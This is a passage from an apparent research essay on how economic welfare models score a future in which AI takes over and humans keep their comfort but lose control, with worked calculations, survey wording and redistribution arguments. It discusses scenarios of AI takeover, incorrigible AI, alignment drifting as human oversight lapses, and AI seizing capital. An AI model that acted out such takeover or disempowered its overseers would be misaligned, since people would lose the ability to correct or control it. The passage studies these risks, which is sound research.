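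The side effects also depend on consumption, not on who holds power. In one simulated version, the risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a human-steered society that got equally rich and took no precautions would face the same danger. Human control would help only if people noticed the danger and reacted, and a corrigible AI is supposed to do that too.

### When extinction comes later

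Besides immediate extinction, Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that serves people well for decades before something goes wrong. Until then, everyday life could look the same as it would under comfortable disempowerment, but the scenario doesn't qualify because human survival isn't secure.

In the most extreme case, extinction is certain and only its date varies. At the baseline settings, the planner accepts a takeover if humanity has at least 196 years left. The minimum is 42 years with γ at 1 and 379 years with γ at 2. The baseline minimum is 196 years because, at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that point makes up about 0.28% of the total score, which is exactly what the planner gains from faster growth.

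So a planner with log utility would choose 42 years of very fast growth under AI rule, followed by everyone's death, over a human-steered world that lasts forever and grows at 1.75%. Growiec and Prettner point out that a planner who didn't discount the future at all would never make this trade, because a future that never ends would be worth infinitely more than one that does.

The next case is an AI that may not be corrigible. Suppose there is a 0.003% chance that everyone dies immediately, and that an AI that can't correct itself would cause extinction after 50 years. The planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance that the AI can't correct itself. This is more than four times the 0.28% chance it accepts of immediate extinction, because a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much. With log utility, the planner would go ahead even if it were certain that the AI couldn't correct itself,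 because 50 years is longer than the 42 years it requires.

With p₃ and p₄ both at 10% and extinction again delayed by 50 years, the planner's choice depends on γ. At γ = 1.5, the planner refuses AI because adopting it scores 58.6, while the world without takeover scores 66.4. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner accepts because adopting AI scores about 599, against 378 for the world without takeover (own calculations).

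In the last group of cases, the danger builds up gradually. If the risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain. At the baseline settings, the planner then never adopts AI unless the link between consumption and risk is too weak to show up in the calculation. Growiec and Prettner also try a risk that levels off, and there the planner accepts a long-run risk of about 0.009% a year, or roughly 1 in 11,000. Takeover therefore quickly becomes unattractive if the AI fails to manage the side effects of its own growth.

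The AI might also stop working. By then people would no longer understand the technology they depend on and couldn't run the factories themselves. Growiec and Prettner think society could fall back to a primitive state amid violent conflict, which may or may not end in extinction. In the model, being unable to run things does harm only if the AI breaks down and people have to produce everything themselves again. A society that kept enough skilled people to take over would score better in this one case, because more of its members would survive.

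### Risk that depends on safety spending

Growiec and Prettner assume that a world without takeover carries no existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise this kind of assumption because stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. In that case, faster growth can reduce total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety.

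As Growiec and Prettner describe it, the extinction risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is

m(t) = m̄ · C(t)^ε · x(t)^β

where m̄ sets the overall level of danger. The risk rises with consumption, and it falls as society withholds more of its output from consumption to spend on safety. The withheld share is 1 − x. Humanity avoids eventual extinction only if x falls towards zero fast enough, meaning that safety eventually takes almost everything the economy produces. A rich society might agree to this because it loses little by consuming less than it could. Risk then rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version, call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer.

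The equation doesn't depend on who chooses x. If an AI and a human government withhold the same share, they get the same risk and score. If the AI sticks to a strict safety budget while voters keep demanding more consumption, the AI-run world scores higher. Comfortable disempowerment therefore counts as a success in this model, provided that "catastrophe" means extinction.

Their criticism also makes takeover look better in Growiec and Prettner's model. Suppose a human-steered world faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, for example from engineered pandemics, and AI rule would remove that risk. The planner would then accept a 3.5% chance of immediate extinction instead of 0.28% (own calculation). Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might equally increase such risks, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

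A planner could also account for harms other than extinction by subtracting a technology's damages from its benefits, and by delaying adoption if the damages may be irreversible. *Regulating transformative technologies* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) cites alongside Jones's paper, belongs to this line of work. In any such calculation, the score of comfortable disempowerment depends on what the planner counts as damage. If only lost output and lost lives count, disempowerment does no damage and scores as a success. If losing control also counts, it would be about as irreversible as damage can be, but the score is undefined until someone decides how large that damage is.

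### Whether the AI's own consumption counts

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the possibility that an AI-run economy could produce a great deal that no person ever uses. They argue that AI is making work cheap much faster than people can keep up with checking it, which gives companies a reason to use AI systems whose results nobody has verified. Some of those results look fine by every available measure but fail to do what people wanted.

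Catalini and colleagues call the resources lost in this way X_A:

X_A = (1 − τ) · (1 − s_v) · L_a

L_a is the amount of work AI does, s_v is the share that people can verify, and τ measures how well the AI is aligned, from 0 to 1. These resources are no longer available for human consumption or for investment. Total welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−rt) · [U(C_Y) + λ·V(X_A)] dt

C_Y is human consumption and r is the discount rate. The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the AI's own use of resources counts. At 0, which Catalini and colleagues call the "parasite view", AI is a tool and any resources it diverts are wasted. At 1, the "successor view", AI systems are humanity's descendants and their consumption is as valid as anyone's. Even a collapse of human consumption would then be acceptable if the AI civilisation gained enough from it.

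This does not distinguish a world that people run from one that AI runs if the AI competently provides what people want, as it does in comfortable disempowerment. If τ is 1, X_A is zero even if people verify nothing, so the λ term drops out and only human consumption is left. Comfortable disempowerment is then a success on both the parasite view and the successor view.

Whether it would last is another question. In the simplified version of the model, alignment needs constant maintenance by people:

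dτ/dt = (1 − τ)·T − τ·η·Δm

Alignment settles at T / (T + η·Δm), where T is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI (Catalini and colleagues write T_nm), Δm is the gap between what AI can do and what people can check, and η is how quickly alignment drifts because of that gap. If η·Δm is 0.1, alignment settles at 0.83 when people spend half their time steering and checking AI, settles at 0.5 when they spend a tenth, and decays to zero when they stop altogether (own calculations).

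People who can't correct their institutions are presumably not steering AI, so in this version their disempowerment erodes their comfort. The AI gradually drifts away from what people want and diverts more and more resources, which reduces human consumption. Catalini and colleagues argue that letting AI systems check each other makes the drift worse, because similar systems have the same blind spots. Their fuller equation also includes some alignment that AI inherits from human-written training data. If this is strong enough to offset the drift, alignment could survive without human effort.

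Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which output explodes while human agency decays, and they want to augment people's abilities so that they can keep up with AI. But their welfare function has no term for agency, so losing it lowers the score only if resources end up misallocated.

### Putting rights and institutions into welfare

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, does make autonomy part of welfare. Where the other models use only consumption, Perrier gives each person i a welfare function

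W_i(x_i, r_i, s)

Here x is what the person consumes, r is the person's autonomy rights, and s is the state of the institutions, including the rules for delegating decisions to AI and for checking what it does. Two people with the same income, health and safety can differ in welfare if only one of them can help change the laws. The human-steered and disempowered worlds therefore no longer automatically score the same.

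Perrier gives two reasons for including autonomy. The first is that many people value it for its own sake, an idea with a long history in welfare economics, for example in Amartya Sen's work on freedom and capabilities. The second is that the value of getting what one wants depends on whether one formed the want freely. If someone is manipulated into wanting a product, getting it is worth less. This second reason bears on a common defence of comfortable disempowerment, that people would get used to it and be content, because their contentment would count for less if the AI had produced it.

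In Perrier's framework, the well-meaning AI in cornucopia may also have the wrong objective. An AI that makes decisions for a person is a delegate, and its divergence is the difference between its own objective and that person's welfare. Growiec and Prettner's AI is perfectly aligned in their model because it maximises consumption, but its objective diverges from people's welfare if that welfare also depends on r and s.

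None of this produces a ranking yet, because Perrier gives no formula or numbers for W. The loss of control could matter a lot, a little or not at all. The paper's main aim is to restate the first welfare theorem, a classic result that market outcomes are efficient under certain conditions. Efficient here means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier shows that the result still holds in an economy full of autonomous AI systems if, among other conditions, every right that matters for welfare is priced, assigned or protected, and nobody manipulates other people's preferences without compensation or regulation.

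The test for efficiency compares only outcomes that have the same institutions. Within an AI-run society, it can show that a different distribution of goods and tradable rights would be better for everyone. It can't show that the society should have elections, because it holds the institutions, s, fixed. A disempowered society and a human-steered one can each pass the test given their own institutions, so the test doesn't rank one above the other.

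Perrier mentions a possible extension that treats human control of institutions as a public good, like clean air, and values it using Lindahl prices. These are hypothetical prices, set separately for each person so that everyone chooses the same amount of the good. The sum of what people would pay for human control would give its value. This would require finding out how much each person would really pay, which Perrier doesn't estimate.

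Some people may be unwilling to give up control for any amount of money. Perrier's companion *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026), on the second welfare theorem, calls an autonomy right "non-fungible" if no amount of goods can exactly offset its loss. If someone would rather keep the right to help change the government, and that right is non-fungible for them, then comfortable disempowerment is a loss for them at any growth rate.

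Under the second welfare theorem, roughly, a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. Perrier shows that this fails for non-fungible rights. Prices and cash transfers can't supply them, so an institution has to assign or protect them directly. A basic income could make everyone in a disempowered society rich, but it couldn't replace such a right. Perrier doesn't claim to know which rights are non-fungible, or for how many people. For someone who would happily trade a vote for a longer and richer life, the vote is fungible, and comfortable disempowerment may well be an improvement.

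## Which assumptions about welfare produce the high score?

Perrier's framework allows a loss of control to lower welfare but doesn't quantify the effect. The models that produce numbers score comfortable disempowerment highly because they assume that only consumption can make one year of life better than another, that being alive is worth the same in every society, and that any future that isn't a catastrophe counts as a success. These assumptions have little to do with AI. They suit the questions economists usually ask, about taxes, hospitals or road safety, where people go on governing themselves whichever option is chosen.

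### Consumption as the only thing that varies

Jones's utility function doesn't include friendship, leisure, useful work or political rights. These are left out mainly to keep the models simple enough to solve. With a single variable that grows at a constant rate, Jones can write the welfare of an entire future as a two-term formula, and readers can check every number in it. Governments also publish detailed consumption figures. There are indices of democracy too, but no agreed way to convert a point on one into dollars or utility.

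Consumption is also a proxy for other good things. Richer countries tend to have cleaner water, better schools and more political freedom, so a model that counts only consumption will often rank societies sensibly. But Growiec and Prettner warn that people pursue imperfect proxies for human flourishing, such as GDP per person or reported life satisfaction. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it as a target. They are worried about the goals people give to an AI, but the planner in their own model also maximises a proxy. In comfortable disempowerment, consumption rises while control disappears, so consumption can't serve as a proxy for control.

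Economists can use the same utility formula, with control left out, either because they believe people don't value control or because they believe people value it highly but have the same amount of it under every option.

Suppose that flow utility is really u(c) + w(a), where a is how far people can direct and correct their institutions and w(a) is what that is worth to them. The gain from choosing policy 1 over policy 2 is then:

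[u(c₁) − u(c₂)] + [w(a₁) − w(a₂)]

If people have equal control under both policies, the second bracket is zero, however large w is. For example, with γ at 2, a tax cut that raises everyone's consumption by 5% lifts flow utility from 6 to about 6.05 (own calculation), whether none or half of the 6 comes from living in a democracy. Someone who values self-government above anything else in a society can still leave it out when analysing a petrol tax, because voters can repeal the tax after the next election.

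Adding the two terms is a simplification, because control might also make consumption more valuable. For example, people might enjoy things more when nobody has manipulated them into wanting them, as Perrier argues. Policies that leave control unchanged would keep their ranking if more consumption is always better, but the size of the gains could change.

Covid-19 restrictions came closer to violating the assumption. Many people objected to losing their freedom of movement, and a model that counts only deaths and consumption leaves out that objection. But the restrictions were temporary, and in democracies voters could remove the governments that introduced them.

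The human-steered world and the comfortably disempowered one have equal consumption but differ in human control. The first bracket is therefore zero, and the whole difference lies in the second, which the standard formula leaves out, so the two worlds get the same score. They are equally good only if people get nothing from control, and neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner argue for that.

The missing bracket could also be negative. Politics takes time, divides families and forces people to make decisions some would rather avoid. If most people would be relieved to stop governing themselves, the standard models score comfortable disempowerment too low.

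### What the life constant may contain

When a policy saves lives, the value of control no longer cancels out, because someone who dies loses it along with everything else. But economists calibrate the value of a year of life to the prices people put on small risks of death, so that value already includes, in principle, whatever control is worth to those people.

Comfortable disempowerment scores 341.7, almost entirely because of Jones's life constant, ū = 7, which contributes 350 units. The consumption term subtracts 8.3.

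A roofer who wants extra pay for a small risk of death is asking to be compensated for the chance of losing the rest of her life. That includes meals and holidays, but also her children, friends, faith and perhaps living in a country whose laws she can help to change. The extra pay is a single sum that doesn't separate the value of each. Jones's formula links part of the total to consumption and puts the rest into ū. If self-government makes her life more worth living, the 7 includes some of its value.

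The model then uses the same constant, 7, for a world without self-government. The score therefore still includes the value of living in a society where people can influence the law, even though people in this world never can again. Correcting this would require splitting the constant into a part that survives the loss of control and a part that doesn't, but Jones's calibration gives only their sum. The sum is enough for analyzing health spending or road safety, but here each 1% of the constant lost with self-government would lower the score by 3.5 units (own calculation).

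The argument doesn't apply in the same way to Growiec and Prettner, who don't infer their constant from anyone's choices about risk. They set flow utility to zero at bare subsistence, which puts the ceiling at exactly 2 when γ is 1.5. A year of life is then valued only for what people consume above subsistence, so the constant includes no value for self-government.

#### How to test whether the constant depends on institutions

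Jones calibrates to a single figure for the United States, so we can't tell from his numbers whether ū would be lower under other institutions. His 2025 paper on safety spending includes simulations that vary the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, but this doesn't help, because any comparison of the two worlds would use the same figure for both.

Comparing rich democracies with poor dictatorships wouldn't show whether institutions affect the value of a year of life, because that value also depends on income. With γ at 2, the model implies that someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, or about $50,000, compared with about $240,000 for the average American (own calculation). The model therefore predicts a low value in a poor dictatorship even if institutions make no difference.

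A better test would track how pay for dangerous work changes when a country gains or loses free elections. If ū includes the value of self-government, workers whose consumption hasn't changed should ask for more money to accept the same risk once they can vote. Economists could also compare citizens with long-term immigrants who do the same jobs but can't vote.

Both tests have obvious confounders. Elections often come with independent unions, safety inspectors and newspapers that report accidents, any of which could raise pay for dangerous work without making life more valuable. Immigrants may accept less for such work because they have fewer jobs to choose from.

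Researchers could instead ask people directly, using a method that health economists call the standard gamble. Each person would choose between living in the comfortably disempowered world for certain and a gamble that offers the human-steered world with probability 1 − p and immediate death with probability p. If p is the risk at which someone finds the two equally attractive, then

u(disempowered) = (1 − p) · u(human-steered)

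Someone who would accept at most a 3% risk of death to live in the human-steered world instead of the disempowered one values a year in the disempowered world at 97% of a year in the human-steered one. Incomes and lifespans are the same in both, so the answer reflects only how much the person values human control. The weakness of this method is that nobody has lived in either world, and people may say they would risk their lives for self-government without meaning it.

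#### Why the constant might not depend on institutions

Most of what people would miss about being alive has little to do with politics. People under dictatorships still fall in love and raise children, and they still take care not to get killed. Perhaps the whole of the constant ū comes from things like love and family, which a benevolent AI government could leave alone or even improve. People might also get used to having no say, in which case any drop in ū would be temporary.

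A single vote almost never decides an election. A worker may therefore personally benefit very little from her share of control, and would have no reason to ask for higher pay because of it.

This last point can also work against the models. Many people care about self-government for their children's sake, or because they think it is right, and their own death wouldn't end it. The roofer doesn't risk her country's democracy when she climbs a ladder, so she doesn't ask for compensation for it. An estimate based on pay for dangerous work would therefore leave out the value of a country's freedom, even for someone who would die to protect it. If researchers found no link between institutions and the value of a statistical life, that would imply that ū doesn't wrongly credit disempowered people with self-government, but control may still have value that these estimates can't measure.

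The constant may also be unreliable when applied to an unfamiliar society. Jones notes that US living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ at 2, flow utility at a fiftieth of US consumption is 7 − 50, or −43, so the formula implies that those lives are far worse than death (own calculation). People in those countries plainly disagree. With log utility the figure is about 2, so the problem may lie more in the curvature than in the constant, and nobody in comfortable disempowerment is poor. But the example shows how badly a number fitted to Americans' choices can fail in a society unlike theirs.

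The evidence from wages and risk therefore supports a ū of about 7 for people who live roughly as Americans do now. Using 7 for people who have permanently lost control of their institutions is an extrapolation that could be harmless, but Jones's calibration gives no reason to think so.

### Survival or catastrophe

Disempowerment has no natural score, unlike extinction, which scores zero. If a model allows only survival or catastrophe, the modeller has to count disempowerment as survival, with full credit, or as catastrophe, with none.

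*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe. It is one of the paper's three existential endpoints, along with human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse. The paper defines it as a permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". Delegating decisions to AI doesn't qualify as long as people have a realistic way to take them back. This definition is very close to that of comfortable disempowerment. However, the paper keeps disempowerment separate from extinction and doesn't say that the two are equally bad.

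Growiec and Prettner give permanent disempowerment a score of zero when it is part of doom and the full utility of consumption when it is part of cornucopia. The two cases seem to differ in how well the AI treats people.

The distinction is sensible, but it leaves no role for control itself and treats badly served survivors as if they were dead. Survivors also can't score worse than the dead, because Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, which rules out negative utility.

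Public estimates of p(doom) have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review, notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who uses it. Two people who both say 20% may be estimating the probability of different events.

### What the expert surveys ask

The best-known figures come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The main question on extinction concerned "future AI advances" and asked how likely they were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

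The survey also used two other versions of the question. One replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other added "within the next 100 years" at the end. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random. The last column comes from the paper's journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
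|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

None of these answers separates the probability of extinction from the probability of disempowerment. An answer of 5% might mean a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 0.5% chance that everyone dies and a 4.5% chance that people live on without any control.

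The word "similarly" makes it especially hard to tell whether comfortable disempowerment counts. A respondent who expects people to be rich and safe would exclude it if the word means about as bad as extinction, but include it if severity refers to how much control people lose, because in comfortable disempowerment they lose all of it. Someone who sees a deliberate handover to a trusted AI as humanity's own choice might not call it disempowerment.

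Another survey item concerns AI systems that become very powerful and reduce the role of humans in making decisions. It can't be used to separate a benevolent takeover from the other outcomes, because it specifies systems with the wrong goals and respondents rated how much concern the scenario deserves, not how likely it is.

The answers also depend on wording in ways that are hard to justify. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of that outcome through loss of control should be no higher than its probability from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for the narrower question was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

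Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI. That is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the median, but it doesn't show what respondents took "disempowerment" to mean.

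AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in its October 2025 FAQ it still described the results as coming soon. The journal version also reports the 2023 answers, so the most recent published figures are three years old. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports an audience's answers to an adapted version of the question at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so this isn't an update of the expert figure. The adapted question still combined extinction with disempowerment.

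### Pricing disempowerment as if it were death

An economist mixes up the two kinds of outcome by taking a probability from one of these surveys and a price from studies of mortality. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending shows how this could happen. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000.

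Jones cites the medians of 5% or 10% from the AI Impacts survey to show that experts take the danger seriously, and describes them as estimates of existential risk. But the risk in his model is one of death, and the survey's figures also include disempowerment. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 a person. If only one of those five percentage points is a risk of death and the other four are comfortable disempowerment, avoiding all five is worth $100,000 a person in the model (own calculation). Avoiding the other four points adds no value because nobody dies in them.

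Jones uses a baseline risk of 1% over the next decade or so, rather than the survey medians, and assumes that spending could eliminate half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if people care only about themselves and not about future generations. With a risk of 0.5%, this falls to 8.3%.

Suppose the 1% risk came from people thinking of extinction and disempowerment together, and half of it is comfortable disempowerment. Optimal spending on AI safety is then 15.8% of GDP if that half counts as a catastrophe and 8.3% if it counts as survival. If nine-tenths of the risk is comfortable disempowerment and counts as survival, only a 0.1% risk of death remains, and Jones finds that optimal spending at that level is zero. The society could still face a 0.9% chance of permanently losing control over its institutions.

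The figure of $10 million a person is what people will pay to avoid death, so it isn't necessarily the right price for disempowerment. Most people would presumably pay less to avoid a comfortable life without political control, and some might pay nothing. But zero is as much a guess as $10 million, and Jones's model uses zero because of how it defines the risk, not because of evidence about what people want.

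### How reclassifying a future changes the decision

Which outcomes count as survival and which as catastrophe can also determine whether the planner adopts AI. In Jones's 2023 model with γ at 2, the world without AI scores 325, while a world with AI, 10% growth and unchanged mortality scores 341.7 whether or not people control it. The planner therefore accepts a risk of catastrophe of up to 4.9%.

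The survey's most common median, 5%, is very close to this cutoff. If all of that 5% is extinction, adopting AI scores 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6, and the planner narrowly refuses. If half a percentage point of it is comfortable disempowerment and counts as survival, the score is 0.955 × 341.7 = 326.3, and the planner adopts (own calculations).

The margin is larger with the 10% median from the question about human inability to control AI. Suppose that 2 of the 10 points are extinction and 8 are comfortable disempowerment. The only difference between these two calculations is the side on which the planner puts the 8 points:

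| Comfortable disempowerment counts as | Share of futures that score 341.7 | Score of adopting AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 98% | 334.8 | Adopt, because 334.8 is above 325 |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 307.5 | Refuse, because 307.5 is below 325 |

These are own calculations, and they treat the survey's answers as an immediate one-time risk, which is how Jones's model represents danger. In general, if e is the probability of extinction and d the probability of comfortable disempowerment, reclassifying the disempowered future changes the decision whenever

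e < δ* < e + d

Whether the classification of disempowerment matters depends largely on the cutoff. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 29%, and the planner adopts AI at a combined risk of 10% however disempowerment is classified. At a combined risk of 50%, close to the mean answer of the Harvard audience, the classification matters again if extinction accounts for less than 29 percentage points.

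Growiec and Prettner's main recommendation, caution about AI, is much less sensitive to this. With γ at 1.5, their planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (The paper's text prints this as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) If p(doom) is 10%, more than 97% of what experts call doom would have to be comfortable disempowerment before the planner adopted AI.

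That robustness comes from their very low cutoff, which results from how rich people already are in their calibration. With Jones's value of a year of life in the same model, the cutoff is about 16%. If p(doom) is 20%, the planner then goes ahead as long as slightly more than a fifth of that risk is comfortable disempowerment (own calculations).

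## Which assumptions about the economy and its safety produce the high score?

The high score also depends on the comfort lasting. In Jones's model, a planner decides once, for everyone, whether to adopt AI. After adoption, people receive what the AI-run economy produces and face no further danger. These are factual assumptions, so a model that counts only consumption and survival can show how far the score falls if one is wrong.

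### Do people receive the output?

In Jones's AI world, consumption per person grows at 10% a year because output does. If AI does nearly all the work, output could grow that fast without people getting much of it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why governments and companies treat people as well as they do. They think voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but that institutions' dependence on people, though less visible, may matter more. Workers run the economy, and their pay has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century. Taxpayers fund the state. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labour, taxes and military service.

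AI could remove all of these reasons. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers loses little revenue if its citizens are ill or badly educated. Automated police don't refuse orders, and they may be able to stop a protest before it starts. This could happen without a plot against humanity, because governments and companies would have less to lose by neglecting people.

Rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income instead of taxes, are a mild version of this. Their citizens tend to take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the mistake matters because the Gulf monarchies show that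 people can live well for decades under a government that needs neither their taxes nor their votes. But Gulf rulers still depend on human soldiers and must worry about revolts, and a state with automated security forces might not.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument unconvincing because, by default, people will still own capital that earns a significant income after wages disappear. It concedes that only a small fraction of people will own such capital.

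That concession matters a great deal in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). In its model, once AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to human work falls towards zero. The share that goes to AI software eventually does too, because software is easy to copy. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public stocks over 0.9.

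Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone a share of the capital, which they couldn't sell, or paying everyone a basic income out of taxes on capital. They expect a tax on the use of AI software to matter less as that software's share of income shrinks. The basic income would have to rise with the economy, and owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against that.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution shifts the problem onto the state. People would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Private ownership has a similar weakness because it relies on courts and police for enforcement. *Dos Capital* collects objections to the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence. In it, Oliver Habryka points out that property hasn't historically been secure against changes this large.

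The token-tax paper recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But whoever controls the legislature later can repeal it, and a disempowered public couldn't stop them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns the legal status of AI agents, relies on politics to protect people from much of this disempowerment, on the grounds that they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That may well hold for some time, but in comfortable disempowerment people have already lost any effective form of that power.

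People might resist before things got that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that speeds up the loss of influence. He expects AI to provoke political movements and serious social conflict, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. This is a good reason to doubt that drift is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what happens once drift is complete and resistance no longer works.

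### How much could people lose?

Households can get poorer while the economy booms. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from Chen's outline, gives an illustrative example in which output jumps by 50% but households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. If their consumption then grows at 2% a year, as in the example, Jones's formula with γ at 2 gives a score of 316.7, below the 325 for a world without AI. If it grows at 10% instead, the score is 338.9 (own calculations).

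Fast growth can make up for a much bigger drop than that. Suppose that consumption falls at once to c₀, where 1 is today's level, and then grows at 10% with mortality unchanged. The AI world ties with the world without AI when

350 − (1/c₀) / 0.12 = 325

This gives 1/c₀ = 3, so consumption could immediately drop to a third of today's level, or about $13,000 a year for the average American, and the AI world would still score the same as the world without AI (own calculation). Consumption would take 11 years to return to today's level and nearly 14 to overtake consumption in the world without AI. If AI also halves mortality, consumption could fall to 6% of today's level and the scores would still be equal. The model would then rate the first eight years as worse than being dead, but the longer lives afterwards would make up for them. In both cases, people in the AI world would start out too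 poor to be called comfortable.

People's share of the economy can also shrink without their consumption falling. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems respect human property but own and accumulate capital themselves, so the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero. If output grows at 10% a year and people's share of it shrinks by 8% a year, their consumption still grows at 2%, and the score is 325 again. After a century, their share would be about one three-thousandth of what it was (own calculation). This decline doesn't lower the score in Jones's model, because only the amount that people consume affects it.

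This works only while the AI systems respect human property. Growiec and colleagues also consider an AI that seizes all the capital. It would then set people's incomes at will, possibly at zero, and redistribution policy would become irrelevant.

Lasting exclusion lowers the score more than a temporary drop does. Suppose that 60% of people enjoy 10% growth while the other 40% stay permanently at today's average consumption, for example because they live on a fixed basic income. The first group scores 341.7 per person and the second 300, so the average is 325 (own calculation). If everyone stays at today's average consumption, the score is 300 and the AI world clearly loses. If mortality also halves, the score rises to 400 and the AI world wins easily.

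There is enough money to share in all of these cases. Chen argues that explosive growth would produce so much that even very wasteful transfers would be effective. The high score therefore depends on whether those who control the output keep sharing it when they no longer need people for anything.

### Does the danger end with adoption?

In the Jones model that produces these scores, AI either kills everyone as soon as it is adopted or never threatens anyone again. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, spreads the risk over a decade or two, but the risk still ends.

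Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger AI system ("step hazard") from the danger of having a system in use ("state hazard"). Step hazard ends when development stops, but state hazard accumulates for as long as the system runs, so a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of human control, so his estimates can't be used as extinction risks, but extinction risk can be divided and added up in the same way. In comfortable disempowerment, AI runs everything permanently, so any state hazard would never end.

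Suppose that AI adds an extinction risk of h a year, for ever. The chance that humanity is still alive after t years is then e^(−ht), so h works like a higher discount rate. With γ at 2, Jones's formula becomes:

U = 7 / (0.01 + m + h) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g + h)

With 10% growth and 1% mortality, the AI world ties with the world without AI when

7 / (0.02 + h) − 1 / (0.12 + h) = 325

Multiplying out gives 325h² + 39.5h − 0.04 = 0, and the positive solution is h = 0.0010, or 0.1% a year.

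Halving mortality raises this to 0.6%, because the half-point fall in mortality offsets another half point of extinction risk.

With log utility, flow utility is 6 + gt after t years, and the score is

U = 6 / (0.02 + h) + g / (0.02 + h)²

The world without AI scores 300 + 50 = 350. Setting g to 10% and solving for a score of 350 gives 0.02 + h = 0.0275, so h is about 0.75%. All of these are own calculations:

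| Case | Yearly extinction risk at which the AI world ties | Average time until extinction | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, same mortality | 0.10% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| γ = 2, half the mortality | 0.60% | 170 years | 45% |
| Log utility, same mortality | 0.75% | 130 years | 53% |

A risk of 0.1% a year would be very hard to distinguish from no risk, because people would have a 90% chance of living under it for a century without seeing anything go wrong. Comfortable disempowerment is defined as a world where survival is secure, but the people living in it could not easily check that it was.

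Even a temporary danger can change the ranking. With γ at 2 and unchanged mortality, a risk of about 0.16% a year for 50 years and none afterwards would also bring the AI world down to 325 (own calculation). Short periods of high risk can have the same effect. Gan discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. If all of that were extinction risk, five months at the cap would use up the 4.9% that Jones's planner accepts.

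The danger could continue if AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or if the economy stops maintaining supply chains that people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that either might happen. Growiec and Prettner's delayed extinction is another danger that outlasts adoption.

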